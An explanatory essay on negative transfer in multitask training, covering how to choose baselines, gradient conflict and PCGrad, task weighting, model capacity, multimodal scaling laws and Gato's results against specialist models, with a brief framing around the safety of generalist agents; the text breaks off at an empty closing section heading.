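# What negative transfer in multitask training implies for the safety of generalist agents

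## What negative transfer is and what it is measured against

Negative transfer is a loss of skill at one task caused by also training a model on other tasks. A model that learns to steer a robot arm, write code and answer medical questions may end up worse at one of those tasks than a model trained only on that task. The opposite effect, positive transfer, occurs when training on one task improves performance on another, and it is a main reason for training on many tasks. A single model can show both effects on different tasks.

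Negative transfer is relevant to AI safety because of generalist agents, which are single models that act over many steps in many different tasks. An early example is Gato, which DeepMind introduced in 2022 to play video games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Current generalist agents are built on large language models. One might infer from negative transfer that such an agent is harder to predict than a specialist, a model trained on one task or one narrow domain. One might also infer that safe behaviour trained on some of its tasks, such as checking before deleting files, will fail to appear on others or will fade under later training. A third possible inference is that the number of tasks an agent performs overstates how general it is. All three assume that joint training did some harm, and whether it did depends on what one compares the agent with.

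### The vocabulary of training

A task is a kind of problem with its own inputs and its own measure of success, such as translating a sentence or finishing a level of a game. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. The gradient is the list of slopes showing how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. Each training step computes the gradient on a new batch of examples, then moves every parameter slightly against its slope to lower the loss.

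In multitask training, one set of parameters serves several tasks. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, write the usual objective as a weighted sum of the tasks' losses:

L = Σₖ wₖ Lₖ(θ, φₖ)

Here θ denotes the parameters that all tasks share, φₖ the parameters specific to task k, and wₖ the weight on task k. Tasks can interfere with each other through θ, because every task updates it and two tasks' gradients with respect to θ may point in opposing directions.

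Language models usually learn in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for the ones that turn out well. Developers can mix tasks at any stage. According to *Harmony in Diversity* (2026), RL on mixed tasks commonly trains one shared model with a separate scoring rule for each domain, for instance whether the final answer is correct in mathematics and what share of tests pass in programming.

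### Transfer as a difference between two scores

If Jᵢ is the score on task i after joint training and Sᵢ is the score after training on task i alone, then transfer on task i is

Tᵢ = Jᵢ − Sᵢ

Transfer is positive when Tᵢ is above zero and negative when it is below. The second term is the single-task baseline. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) gives an equivalent definition using expected error, so the sign is reversed. It also requires both terms to come from the same learning algorithm, run once with the other tasks' data and once without. If a jointly trained model is compared with the best known single-task method instead, the gap may reflect the difference in methods rather than the extra tasks.

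Mueller and colleagues demonstrated negative transfer with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They made two tasks from it, each with 25,000 pictures. Training on both together raised accuracy on the first. When they randomly shuffled the second task's labels, so that a boot might be labeled "shirt", and trained on both again, accuracy on the first task fell below that of a model trained on the first task alone. The first task was identical in both runs, so a task's transfer score depends on which other tasks it is trained with.

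A hypothetical example with three tasks shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose each specialist trains with one unit of compute (the total arithmetic used in training) and the generalist trains with three units, one for each task.

| Task | Specialist | Generalist | Transfer | Specialists, with A's compute tripled | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | +10 | 92 | −2 |
| B | 60 | 75 | +15 | 60 | +15 |
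| C | 70 | 54 | −16 | 70 | −16 |
| Mean | 70 | 73 | +3 | 74 | −1 |

The generalist looks better in the first comparison because its mean is three points higher, but it is 16 points worse for anyone who needs task C. If the specialist on A gets the same three units that the generalist had and scores 92, the generalist's gain of 10 on A becomes a loss of 2 and its lead in the mean disappears, even though the generalist itself has not changed.

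*KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports a similar, real case. Three copies of a language model with 410 million parameters each trained for 2,000 steps, one on code, one on science and one on fiction. A fourth copy trained for 6,000 steps on an equal mixture, so it matched the three specialists' combined compute and saw roughly as much of each domain as the specialist did. The mixed model had a higher (worse) loss than the specialists on code (1.964 against 1.879) and science (2.639 against 2.557), but a lower loss on fiction (2.083 against 2.219). Averaged over the three domains, the mixed model and the specialists differ by less than half a percent. The breakdown comes from one random seed of a small model, so the exact differences deserve little weight, but the average hides that the mixed model did worse in two domains and better in the third.

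Researchers differ on when a whole model counts as a case of negative transfer. *Teacher-guided multi-task learning for integrated plasma monitoring on EAST (2026)*, a study of four monitoring tasks at a fusion experiment, uses a strict rule under which a model counts if even one task falls below its baseline. All ten of the study's best conventional multitask models showed negative transfer by this rule, although one of the four tasks beat its baseline in all ten. The generalist in the table also shows negative transfer by this rule, regardless of its mean.

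Whether joint training appears to help or hurt a task also depends on the score used. Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2025), in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, trained one network to predict how drug compounds act on 244 protein targets, treating each target as a task. Joint training improved 137 tasks by one standard measure of ranking accuracy and 94 by another. In Kang's *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), a jointly trained network caught more of the alloys that can form glassy solids (72% against 62%), but its overall ranking of alloys became slightly worse, by a margin that may be noise.

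### Four baselines

"Trained alone" doesn't specify how large the specialist was or how much data and compute it had. These quantities constrain one another, so no comparison can equalise all of them. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study from high-energy physics, uses a common estimate that training a model with N parameters on T tokens, or pieces of data, takes 6NT operations. If three specialists of the same size each train on the same amount of data, a generalist of that size needs three times one specialist's compute to see as much of each task as they did. With only one specialist's compute, it sees a third as much of each task.

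*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measures transfer between pairs of languages against a baseline of equal data per task. It records the loss that a model reaches after 42 billion tokens of one language, then counts how many tokens a model trained half on that language and half on another needs to reach the same loss. At exactly 84 billion the transfer score is zero, because the bilingual model has then also seen 42 billion tokens of the first language, though it has used twice the compute. If it needs fewer tokens, the second language helped. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese help one another, while Urdu and Pashto show significant interference with every other language in the study.

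The amount of data for the target task also matters. Wang and colleagues point out that with very little data the baseline is weak and almost any help improves on it, whereas with plenty of data even a slightly different companion task can do harm. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) describes that pattern in multilingual models, where the languages with the most data are especially prone to negative transfer. A single comparison may therefore show the effect at only one dataset size. Millinghoffer and colleagues instead fit a curve across sizes, modelling the score after n examples as c − exp(b − an), where a governs how fast the score rises and c is its ceiling. Across their tasks, the gain from joint training correlated with a higher ceiling (a rank correlation of 0.51) and hardly at all with a faster rise.

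Multitask and single-task training can be compared at equal total compute, since extra tasks use compute even when they help. The high-energy physics study trained networks to identify the particles behind sprays of debris called jets, with or without four additional tasks. The additional tasks improved identification for the same number of jets seen, but raised the processing time from 73 to 101 microseconds per jet. The advantage remained when both versions had the same compute. The multitask version did best with a larger model and less data than the single-task version, so a comparison at one fixed model size or amount of data would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

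"Equal compute" can also mean equal to one specialist or equal to all of them together. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026), which applies RL to language models, training five four-billion-parameter specialists took 5,220 GPU-hours in total, while training the mixed model took 3,042. Together the specialists used over 70% more compute than the mixed model, but each used less than it did, with mathematics using the most at 1,824 GPU-hours. Training longer does not always fix the mismatch. When *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing* (2026) matched compute by repeating each batch seven times, the model memorised its examples and its loss on new ones rose from 2.02 to 3.39. The 92 in the invented example therefore depends on the specialist on A having data left to learn from.

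Whether multitask training appears to hurt performance can depend on the size of the specialist networks used for comparison. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained networks on tasks such as estimating depth and finding edges in photographs of buildings. On average, the total loss of networks that handled four tasks was 10.69% worse than that of four specialists each the same size as the multitask network, but 4.86% better than that of four specialists each a quarter of that size. Size here means the amount of arithmetic needed to process one image, so the second comparison is relevant to a robot with a fixed amount of computation for running its models, but is not a good measure of the computation needed to train them.

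**Pretraining followed by fine-tuning** gives the broad model further training on a single task before testing it on that task. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, tested robot controllers before and after fine-tuning. On 16 simulated tasks that the broad model had seen in pretraining, it beat single-task controllers on three and lost on four. After fine-tuning, it won on three and lost on one, and was clearly better overall. An error in how the team scaled the pretraining data may have held back the version without fine-tuning. Still, a fine-tuned copy is specialized for one task, so its success is weak evidence about a generalist that has to do every task with one set of parameters. The advantage from pretraining can also disappear with more training. Longpre and colleagues found that models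 trained from scratch on one language overtook fine-tuned multilingual models after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

The right baseline depends on the question. Someone choosing between one generalist and a set of specialists on a fixed compute budget should equalise total compute. To find out whether the tasks damaged one another, a comparison should hold model size and data per task equal, since otherwise the effect of too little training on a task can be mistaken for interference. The three inferences about safety concern damage between tasks, so the second comparison is more relevant to them.

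### Failures that resemble it

Catastrophic forgetting is a loss of skill at an earlier task caused by later training on another. It is naturally measured against the model's own earlier score, whereas measuring negative transfer requires a second model that never saw the other tasks. In *CARE-RL* (2026), RL on instruction following raised a language model's score from 28.7 to 38.6. Further rounds on chat and then mathematics lowered it to 36.7, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. An obvious remedy is to put some instruction-following data back into the later rounds. Joint training includes that data throughout, so a shortfall there needs another explanation. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) makes it possible to distinguish forgetting from negative transfer by training specialists, a model on four domains in sequence, and a model on all four at once, all from the same starting point.

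Failure on unfamiliar inputs is also distinct from negative transfer, because a specialist can suffer from it too. In the robot experiments, training on many tasks helped more when the inputs were unfamiliar. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* reports that the fine-tuned broad model beat the single-task controllers on three of the 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions, and on ten when conditions differed from those in training.

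A model may also be too small. If it is too small even for task C alone, a specialist of the same size will fail too, and transfer on C will be near zero even though both score poorly. The harder case is a model with room for any one of its tasks but not for all of them. The formula then gives true negative transfer, but a larger model may not show it. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's Whisper, adding other languages and tasks made small models worse at transcribing English and the largest ones better. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a model can cover four times as many languages with no loss on any of them if it has 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the training data.

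## How training on one task can damage another

Researchers usually propose three causes of interference, the process behind negative transfer. Two tasks may need opposite changes to the same parameters. One task may have such large gradients, or so much data, that training mostly improves that task. Or the network may be too small for everything it has to learn. *Joint Modeling in Recommendations* (2025), a survey of recommender systems, gives opposing gradients and dominant gradients as the two main reasons. Each cause suggests its own remedy (a different training algorithm, different task weights or a larger model), so trying the remedies is one way to identify the cause.

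### Conflicting gradients

Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. The inner product multiplies the gradients' matching entries and adds the results, and a negative total means that the gradients point more than 90 degrees apart. If training moves the parameters against a direction d by a small step size η, the loss of task k changes by about −η(gₖ · d), where gₖ is that task's gradient and gₖ · d is its inner product with d. This is a first-order estimate, which means it ignores the curvature of the loss.

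Suppose two tasks share two parameters and have the gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 1). Their inner product is −3, so they conflict. Ordinary multitask training adds them to get (−2, 1) and steps against the sum with learning rate η. To first order, task 1's loss rises by 2η, while task 2's falls by 7η. Each task's gradient raises the other's loss by 3η, because the inner product is the same in either order. Task 2's own gradient lowers its loss by 10η, more than enough to offset that increase, but task 1's own gradient lowers its loss by only η.

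PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", is a method that Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed for this situation. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. It replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

where ‖g₂‖² is the squared length of g₂, and it treats g₂ in the same way. Here g₁ becomes (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−3, 1) = (0.1, 0.3), and g₂ becomes (−3, 1) + 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum is (0.1, 1.3).

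| Method | Direction | Task 1's loss, per unit of η | Task 2's loss | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | (−2, 1) | +2 | −7 | −5 |
| PCGrad | (0.1, 1.3) | −0.1 | −1 | −1.1 |

Both losses now fall, but task 2 progresses at a seventh of its earlier rate and the summed loss falls much more slowly. Ordinary training without projection would have taken the same step with a weight of 4 on task 1 and 1.3 on task 2, since 4g₁ + 1.3g₂ = (0.1, 1.3). Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) prove in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that PCGrad is, in general, equivalent to choosing new task weights at every step.

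Yu and colleagues blame a "tragic triad" of conflicting gradients, gradients of very different lengths, and high curvature. They don't think conflict is harmful by itself, since the summed gradient is still the correct direction for lowering the summed loss. In the example, the predicted gain of 7 for task 2 and loss of 2 for task 1 assume a straight slope. If the loss curves steeply upward, task 2 gains less than 7, task 1 loses more than 2, and training may stall. One of their theorems shows that a PCGrad step lowers the summed loss at least as much as an ordinary step under certain conditions, which include all three parts of the triad. However, the theorem also requires a step at least twice as long as the longest one for which their convergence theorem holds, so the two guarantees never apply to the same step.

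The experimental results were more impressive. Meta-World is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button. A single network trained with ordinary multitask RL learned fewer than half of the tasks in both a set of 10 and a set of 50. With PCGrad, it learned all 10 in the smaller set and about 70% of the larger one. Separate networks, each trained on one task, eventually did as well, but they needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50. Judging by these results, ordinary joint training caused severe negative transfer, and changing the gradients was enough to remove it.

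### Dominant gradients and unequal datasets

A task can also suffer when its gradient doesn't conflict with another task's. Suppose two tasks have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 10), which are at right angles. A step against their sum lowers both losses. But many training methods rescale their steps, and if every step has length one, almost all of it goes toward lowering task 2's loss. Task 1's loss falls by about 0.1 per step, compared with 1 if it trained alone. After the same number of steps, the multitask model will probably be worse at task 1 than a model trained only on that task.

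Gradients often differ in size only because the tasks' losses use different scales. A network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, learns to label each pixel and estimate its depth. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, found that the labelling loss was about ten times the depth loss. Most of the best models were trained with less than a fifth of the total weight on labelling. *AutoScale* (2025) provides a procedure for choosing fixed task weights from measurements such as the relative size and direction of the gradients.

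Unequal datasets can have a similar effect. In the regression part of the alloy study, Kang trained one network to predict both hardness, with about 800 examples, and electrical resistivity, with a dataset of varying size. As the resistivity data grew from 1,000 to 5,000 examples, the share of variation in hardness that the predictions explained rose from 0.83 to 0.87. At 25,000 examples it had fallen to 0.76. The average cosine similarity between the two tasks' gradients, which measures how closely their directions agree, was −0.0002. The spread around that average was over a hundred times larger, so the minus sign is weak evidence of the conflict Kang takes it to hint at. Imbalance is a better explanation, because the harm grew with the size of the resistivity dataset.

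Giving a small task more weight helps only up to a point, since the network may start to memorise its few examples. Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into French, using 41 million examples, and into Romanian, using 610,000. One sampling ratio, near 30 to 70, was best for both languages on new text. PCGrad and similar methods weighted the languages almost equally and did markedly worse. The right weight for a task therefore depends partly on how much data it has, which can't be determined from its gradients alone.

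### The dispute over multitask optimisers

Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad and several similar methods with ordinary training, which adds the losses together, on three image benchmarks and on Meta-World. They gave ordinary training the usual safeguards against memorising examples, such as a penalty on large parameters. No specialised method consistently did better. This is evidence against conflict being the main cause of negative transfer, because if it were, methods that remove conflict should beat ordinary training.

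On Meta-World's 10 tasks, ordinary training matched PCGrad once the researchers rescaled the rewards, enlarged the store of past attempts and added the parameter penalty. They think the earlier baseline did poorly because it lacked reward rescaling. On the 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant, and a PCGrad run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for ordinary training. These findings remove much of the support that the original robot results gave the conflict explanation.

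"In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning" suggests that when specialised multitask training methods help, they do so mainly by preventing overfitting. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, ordinary training without safeguards against overfitting brought most tasks' training losses close to the minimum. The network learned its training examples easily but had more trouble with new photographs. The paper also examines a method that randomly drops gradient entries whose signs disagree between tasks. Dropping entries without looking at their signs worked about equally well, which is hard to explain if disagreement between tasks was the problem.

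Xin and colleagues trained models to translate from English into pairs of languages, using small models to make interference worse. For each pair they trained 54 ordinary models, one for each combination of nine sampling ratios and six learning rates, and plotted the best score in one language for each score in the other. For French with Chinese and French with German, the specialised methods reached points on this trade-off curve but none beyond it. The task weights implied by these methods barely changed during most runs, so fixed weights could have produced the same results.

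Earlier papers may have gone wrong in how they tuned learning rates. Researchers often try only three widely spaced values. Shifting that grid changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did, so a new method can appear better because the method it was compared with was poorly tuned. On CelebA, published error rates for ordinary training ranged from 8.71% to 9.99%.

The two critiques disagree about how carefully a developer must weight the losses in ordinary training. Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were enough, even on Cityscapes, where the losses are very unequal. Xin and colleagues found that the balance of losses mattered a great deal on the same dataset. Either way, a developer doesn't need to remove conflict between tasks at each step to get the best available results on these benchmarks.

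That leaves open whether conflict explains which tasks are harmed. Mueller and colleagues first compared single-task and multitask networks at moments when their training losses were equal. If joint training harmed a task only by keeping its training loss too high, the two networks would do equally well on new examples at those moments. But for tasks with large positive or negative transfer, their performance on new examples differed within a few passes through the data, in some cases when the training loss was still a million times its final value.

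They then looked for another feature of training that could explain the gap. One candidate was sharpness, or how much the loss rises when the parameters shift slightly. Researchers have linked it to poor results on new data. They divided CIFAR-100, a set of small images, into 20 tasks. Joint training lowered accuracy by 8.8 percentage points for fruits and vegetables and raised it by 3.9 points for large herbivores, yet it led to sharper solutions for both. Two other measures, based on how gradients vary and how large they are early in training, also did not distinguish the tasks that gained from those that lost.

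Their most direct test of conflict used three of the 20 tasks: flowers, fish and a group of vehicles. They trained each with random sets of 1, 4, 9 or 19 companion tasks and measured how closely its gradient matched the combined one. In all three cases, more conflict correlated with sharper solutions. For flowers and vehicles, conflict had no significant correlation with accuracy on new pictures (0.18 and 0.21). For fish, more conflict unexpectedly correlated with higher accuracy, and strongly (0.76). Part of the reason may be that a large set of companions dilutes the target task's gradient but also supplies more pictures to learn from.

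This is good evidence against using gradient conflict as a general predictor of negative transfer. It is weaker evidence that conflict never causes negative transfer, because it covers only three tasks from one image dataset and the companion sets differed in more than gradient conflict. Conflict could still matter when the gradients also differ greatly in size, as Yu and colleagues proposed.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) noted that PCGrad works well only if it projects the gradients in random order, which suggests that removing the "conflicting" part is not always right. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) acknowledges that such methods can harm performance. New ones keep appearing, including *CRLoMTL* (2026), which is designed to resolve conflicts with less computation. *Uncovering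 Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes the behaviour of multitask gradient methods in RL on language models as largely untested.

Some recent papers still attribute the damage directly to conflicting gradients. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports that the gradients for writing a report and for meeting clinical constraints had negative similarity 53.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence of conflict than it seems, because two unrelated gradients would have negative similarity about half the time.

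*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes extending open language models to images and other media, provides a better case. During training on mixed data, the models' loss on text slowly rose. A lower learning rate reduced the rise but didn't eliminate it, and the developers ruled out weight decay as the cause. The rise appeared when text and other data were both well represented, but not when either made up nearly all of the mixture. If the problem were simply too little text, the damage should have been worst where text was scarcest. The developers therefore consider the pattern consistent with gradient interference, although the evidence is indirect.

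The Apertus case also differs from some of the benchmarks in the dispute. On CelebA, the network could fit its training examples almost perfectly, so memorisation was the main problem. Large models usually see most of their pretraining data only once or a few times, and a training loss that stops falling is itself a problem. The translation experiments are a closer comparison because Xin and colleagues saw very little overfitting with French and Chinese. Ordinary training still matched the specialised methods in those experiments. But the models were small and handled only text, so the result may not fully apply to large models trained on several kinds of data.

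### Limited capacity and the effect of model size

If tasks compete for room in a network, a larger network should reduce the harm, measured against a specialist that has grown by the same amount. Xin and colleagues made their translation models up to four times as deep and improved the whole trade-off between French and Chinese. Training the deepest model was slightly faster than training the original with a specialised method that computes each task's gradient separately, so the extra depth was a better use of computation. But a deeper specialist would probably have improved too, so this doesn't show that negative transfer decreased.

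Multilingual models offer more direct evidence. Extra languages can harm a model of fixed size, an effect that the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the "curse of multilinguality". Longpre and colleagues estimated its size with the formula

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens for each language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the training runs. The estimates φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04 mean that four times as many languages raise the capacity term by about a sixth and lower the data term by about 5%. Other languages therefore take up some room but also reduce the amount of data each one needs. The capacity term falls as N grows, so a larger model pays a smaller penalty. This is an average, though, and individual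 pairs of languages can do much worse.

For text, images and sound, a larger model seems to solve only part of the problem. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, ran 268 experiments on models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters. These were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. When no data repeats, their formula for the loss on one type of data is

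L = E + A / [N exp(c(1 − h))]^α + B / [D exp(s)]^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, h is the share of training data that belongs to the target type, and D is its number of tokens. A negative c means that other data reduces the number of parameters effectively available to the target. The quantity s is the sum of the other types' effects on how much the model learns from each target token, weighted by each type's share of the data. The table gives the fitted values.

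| Target | Effective parameters when the target is 10% of the data | Effect of text | Effect of images | Effect of sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66% | – | −0.56 | None clear |
| Images | 47% | −0.58 | – | None clear |
| Sound | 19% | −0.10 | −0.80 | – |

The capacity penalty shrinks as the model grows, because N divides the whole term. The interference in the last three columns comes from the data term, which doesn't contain N, so only more data for the target or a different mixture reduces it. The team estimates that adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens.

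This separation is partly an assumption, because the researchers chose a formula in which one penalty depends on model size and the other doesn't. It has some support from runs they didn't use to fit the formula, including one with a 12.6-billion-parameter model. Eight of nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the measured values.

The effects are also lopsided. Training on images greatly harms performance on sound, but training on sound has no clear effect on performance on images. Longpre and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between how much one language helps another and how much the other helps it. Gradient conflict alone can't easily explain this asymmetry because, to first order, it harms both tasks equally. Differences in gradient size, data or capacity must also matter.

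Liew, Suzuki and Tokui measured the effect of model size more directly in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026). They trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters on text and then on mixtures of text and image captions. Mixtures with more captions lowered caption loss but raised text loss. The difference in caption loss between mixtures shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of model size, so it was about four times smaller in the largest model than in the smallest. The difference in text loss hardly changed. Some of the increase in text loss may be forgetting, because the models began with text alone, although most of the mixtures still included text.

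The two studies are compatible. In the mixture-of-experts models, text lost the least in effective capacity to other data but suffered substantial interference from images on the data side. That kind of penalty would remain in a larger model, as Liew and colleagues observed. But their models are small by current standards, so neither formula is reliable for models hundreds of times larger.

How a network shares its parameters may matter as well as how many it has. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by a team at Meta and the University of Oxford, kept the amount of image data fixed and added up to four times as much text. Both image understanding and image generation improved steadily. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted those two abilities separately, text helped understanding but harmed generation. The Meta and Oxford models processed text and images in separate feed-forward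 layers, the parts of a network that transform each token on its own, while Khandelwal's team found no such division among its experts. The two teams also generated images by different methods, so the layers may not fully explain why their results differed. Still, the Meta and Oxford team found that separate feed-forward layers reduced competition between tasks, while shared attention layers, which combine information across tokens, helped the tasks support one another.

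## Gato and later agents compared with specialists

Many experiments on interference use similar tasks, such as translating into two languages. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single network of 1.18 billion parameters trained on 604 far more varied tasks, most of them in games and simulators. The network handles words, images, joint angles and button presses as one sequence of tokens, and it learns to predict the next token when that token is text or an action. When it plays a game, it receives the latest screen, outputs a token for a button press, and then receives the next screen.

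Gato learned to act by imitation. For the simulated tasks, DeepMind recorded specialist RL agents as they learned, then trained Gato on attempts that reached at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score. On more than 450 tasks, Gato got at least halfway from random play to the specialist's level. This measures how well Gato copied the specialists, but it doesn't measure transfer, because they learned from rewards and Gato did not.

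### Gato's results against narrower models

The best baseline in the paper is an Atari specialist with the same architecture and the same 1.18 billion parameters as Gato, trained only on 51 Atari games. It beat the average human at 44 of them, while Gato did so at 23. In the other seven games, the agents that supplied the training data also played worse than the average human. The specialist therefore beat the average human wherever its data contained play that good, and Gato often didn't. Since both networks were the same size and learned by imitation, the gap is good evidence that adding the other tasks made Gato somewhat worse at Atari.

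It is less clear why Gato did worse than a specialist on Atari games. Gato had to divide a fixed capacity and training budget among all its tasks, and the 51 Atari games made up only 9.5% of its training examples. A specialist trained for as many steps would have practised them about ten times as much. But lack of practice may not be the main explanation, because the Atari dataset was small. Gato trained on about 524 billion tokens, and 9.5% of that is enough to go through the 1.26 billion tokens of Atari data roughly 40 times. That makes limited capacity or interference between tasks more likely.

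Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network might close the gap. They kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time. Its scores rose with size across three versions, from 79 million parameters to 1.18 billion. As with the deeper translation models, though, specialists might have improved just as much with the same increase in size.

Another possible confound is that Gato has to work out which task it faces. It receives no task label, only part of a demonstration, and it can attend to just 1,024 tokens at a time, which may cover only a few moments of play. If two tasks have similar inputs and controls, Gato may start doing the wrong one, whereas a specialist has fewer tasks to confuse. This probably matters little in Atari, where the games look very different, but elsewhere it could lower a generalist's score without reducing its skill at the task.

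A second specialist provides a much weaker comparison, although its results look even more impressive. It had 79 million parameters, about a fifteenth as many as Gato, and succeeded 96.6% of the time across the 50 robot-arm tasks in Meta-World. Gato trained on 45 of these tasks and scored above 80% of its teacher's level on 35 of them, but above 90% on only three. These figures use different measures, and Gato had access to the simulator's internal state and to unlimited variations of each task, which the specialist did not. The specialist's result still shows that a small network can learn all 50 tasks, so the number of tasks alone can't explain a poor score.

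On a real robot arm, joint training made little difference. Gato and an earlier single-task imitation method both had to stack a red block on a blue one, using shapes that were absent from the training data. Gato succeeded 50.2% of the time and the earlier method 49%, a difference that could easily be chance. On individual sets of shapes, Gato ranged from 11 points better than the earlier method to 6 points worse.

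The team also tested whether Gato's training helped with new tasks. They withheld four tasks, pretrained networks on different parts of the remaining data, and fine-tuned each network on a limited number of demonstrations. To save compute, they used a version with 364 million parameters.

| Withheld task | Pretraining on everything | Pretraining on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result | No benefit |
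| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Best result, by a smaller margin | Worse than no pretraining |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than pretraining on that world alone | Some benefit |
| Atari boxing | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining |

The apple task came from DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment that supplied 254 of Gato's 604 tasks. Pretraining on the other DeepMind Lab tasks was enough for a nearly perfect score. Text and images may have helped on the apple task because the scenes look fairly natural. In boxing, even pretraining on other Atari games hurt performance, which the team attributes to the game's unusual appearance. These results are only a rough guide to when transfer occurs, because they cover just one withheld task from each of four environments.

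The clearest benefit came from a small change to the stacking task. The team collected 500 demonstrations of the robot stacking blue on green, a combination absent from Gato's training data. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. However, Gato had already been trained on thousands of recordings of the same arm stacking red on blue, so its training on Atari games and captions may have contributed nothing.

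### A generalist or a store of policies

Critics argued that Gato is better described as a distillation of many specialists, meaning one network trained to imitate the policies of others. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. On this view, Gato identifies which environment it is in and runs the matching policy, so it is no more general than a set of separate policies with a short program for choosing between them. Anyone with a new task would still have to fine-tune Gato, and could instead fine-tune the most similar specialist without training Gato first. The results on withheld tasks give this argument some support, since the benefit of pretraining came mainly from closely related data.

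Reed and colleagues recorded Gato's activity halfway through its layers on 11 tasks. The recordings clustered by task, with tasks from the same domain close together, and even the withheld pole task landed next to a related one. These clusters don't settle whether Gato is a store of policies or shares skills between tasks. A store of policies would produce them because it has to identify the task before it can choose a policy, but a network that shares skills also has to identify the task.

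One reply is that separate specialists aren't always available. No RL agent produced Gato's captions or web text. Demonstrations can come from people, or from agents that nobody kept. Some policies depend on information that exists only in a simulator, such as the exact position of every object, so they can't run on a real robot, but a network that sees only camera images can still learn from recordings of those policies. This is a convincing reason to build a model like Gato, but it doesn't show that data from one task improved performance on another.

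Another reply is that dissimilar tasks should start to help one another as models grow and train on more tasks. The critics accepted that this might happen but objected that extra scale would help narrower models too, so a broad model should have to outperform one trained only on related tasks with the same compute.

A model that merely stores policies should do no better than the specialists on the tasks it has learned, and should fail in an environment for which it has no policy. A model that shares skills across tasks could do better on both counts, but it could also apply a skill where it doesn't belong. Reed and colleagues give the example of fighting, learned in arcade games, carrying over to the wrong context. If the critics are right about Gato, that danger is small unless Gato misidentifies its task, but it would grow as later agents became more genuinely general.

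### Generalists that learn quickly and then stall

Gato had the advantage of copying agents that had already learned its tasks. A generalist that learns by trial and error can stop improving before specialists do. Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning*, studied agents that trained on many variations of an environment, such as different levels of a game or different chairs to push. They called these agents generalists, although the range of tasks was much narrower than Gato's. The generalists learned faster than specialists at first, because the variations began in similar ways. For example, an agent has to approach a chair before pushing it, whatever the chair's shape. Later the generalists levelled off, while agents that trained on only a few variations reached higher scores.

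A simple maze shows how this can happen. The agent starts in a long corridor that leads to five possible goals, and a number in its input specifies which one to reach. The generalist quickly learned to move right along the corridor, but it then continued to the middle goal regardless of the number. It had learned to ignore the number because it was irrelevant in the corridor, and the agent needed much more experience to start using it.

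Jia and colleagues then made five copies of the stalled agent and trained each on one goal. The copies soon mastered their goals, and the original agent improved quickly once it could learn from their demonstrations. Its network stayed the same throughout, so the agent had not stalled because its network was too small. The team used the same method on harder problems, including video games with 1,024 training levels. For these games, they typically trained 75 specialists, each on four of the most difficult levels.

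These specialists started as copies of the generalist and kept what it had learned from joint training, so they are not strictly single-task baselines. Their success suggests that joint training helped early on and interfered later. A comparison could therefore find positive transfer at one point in training and negative transfer at a later one.

### Later agents in games and simulated worlds

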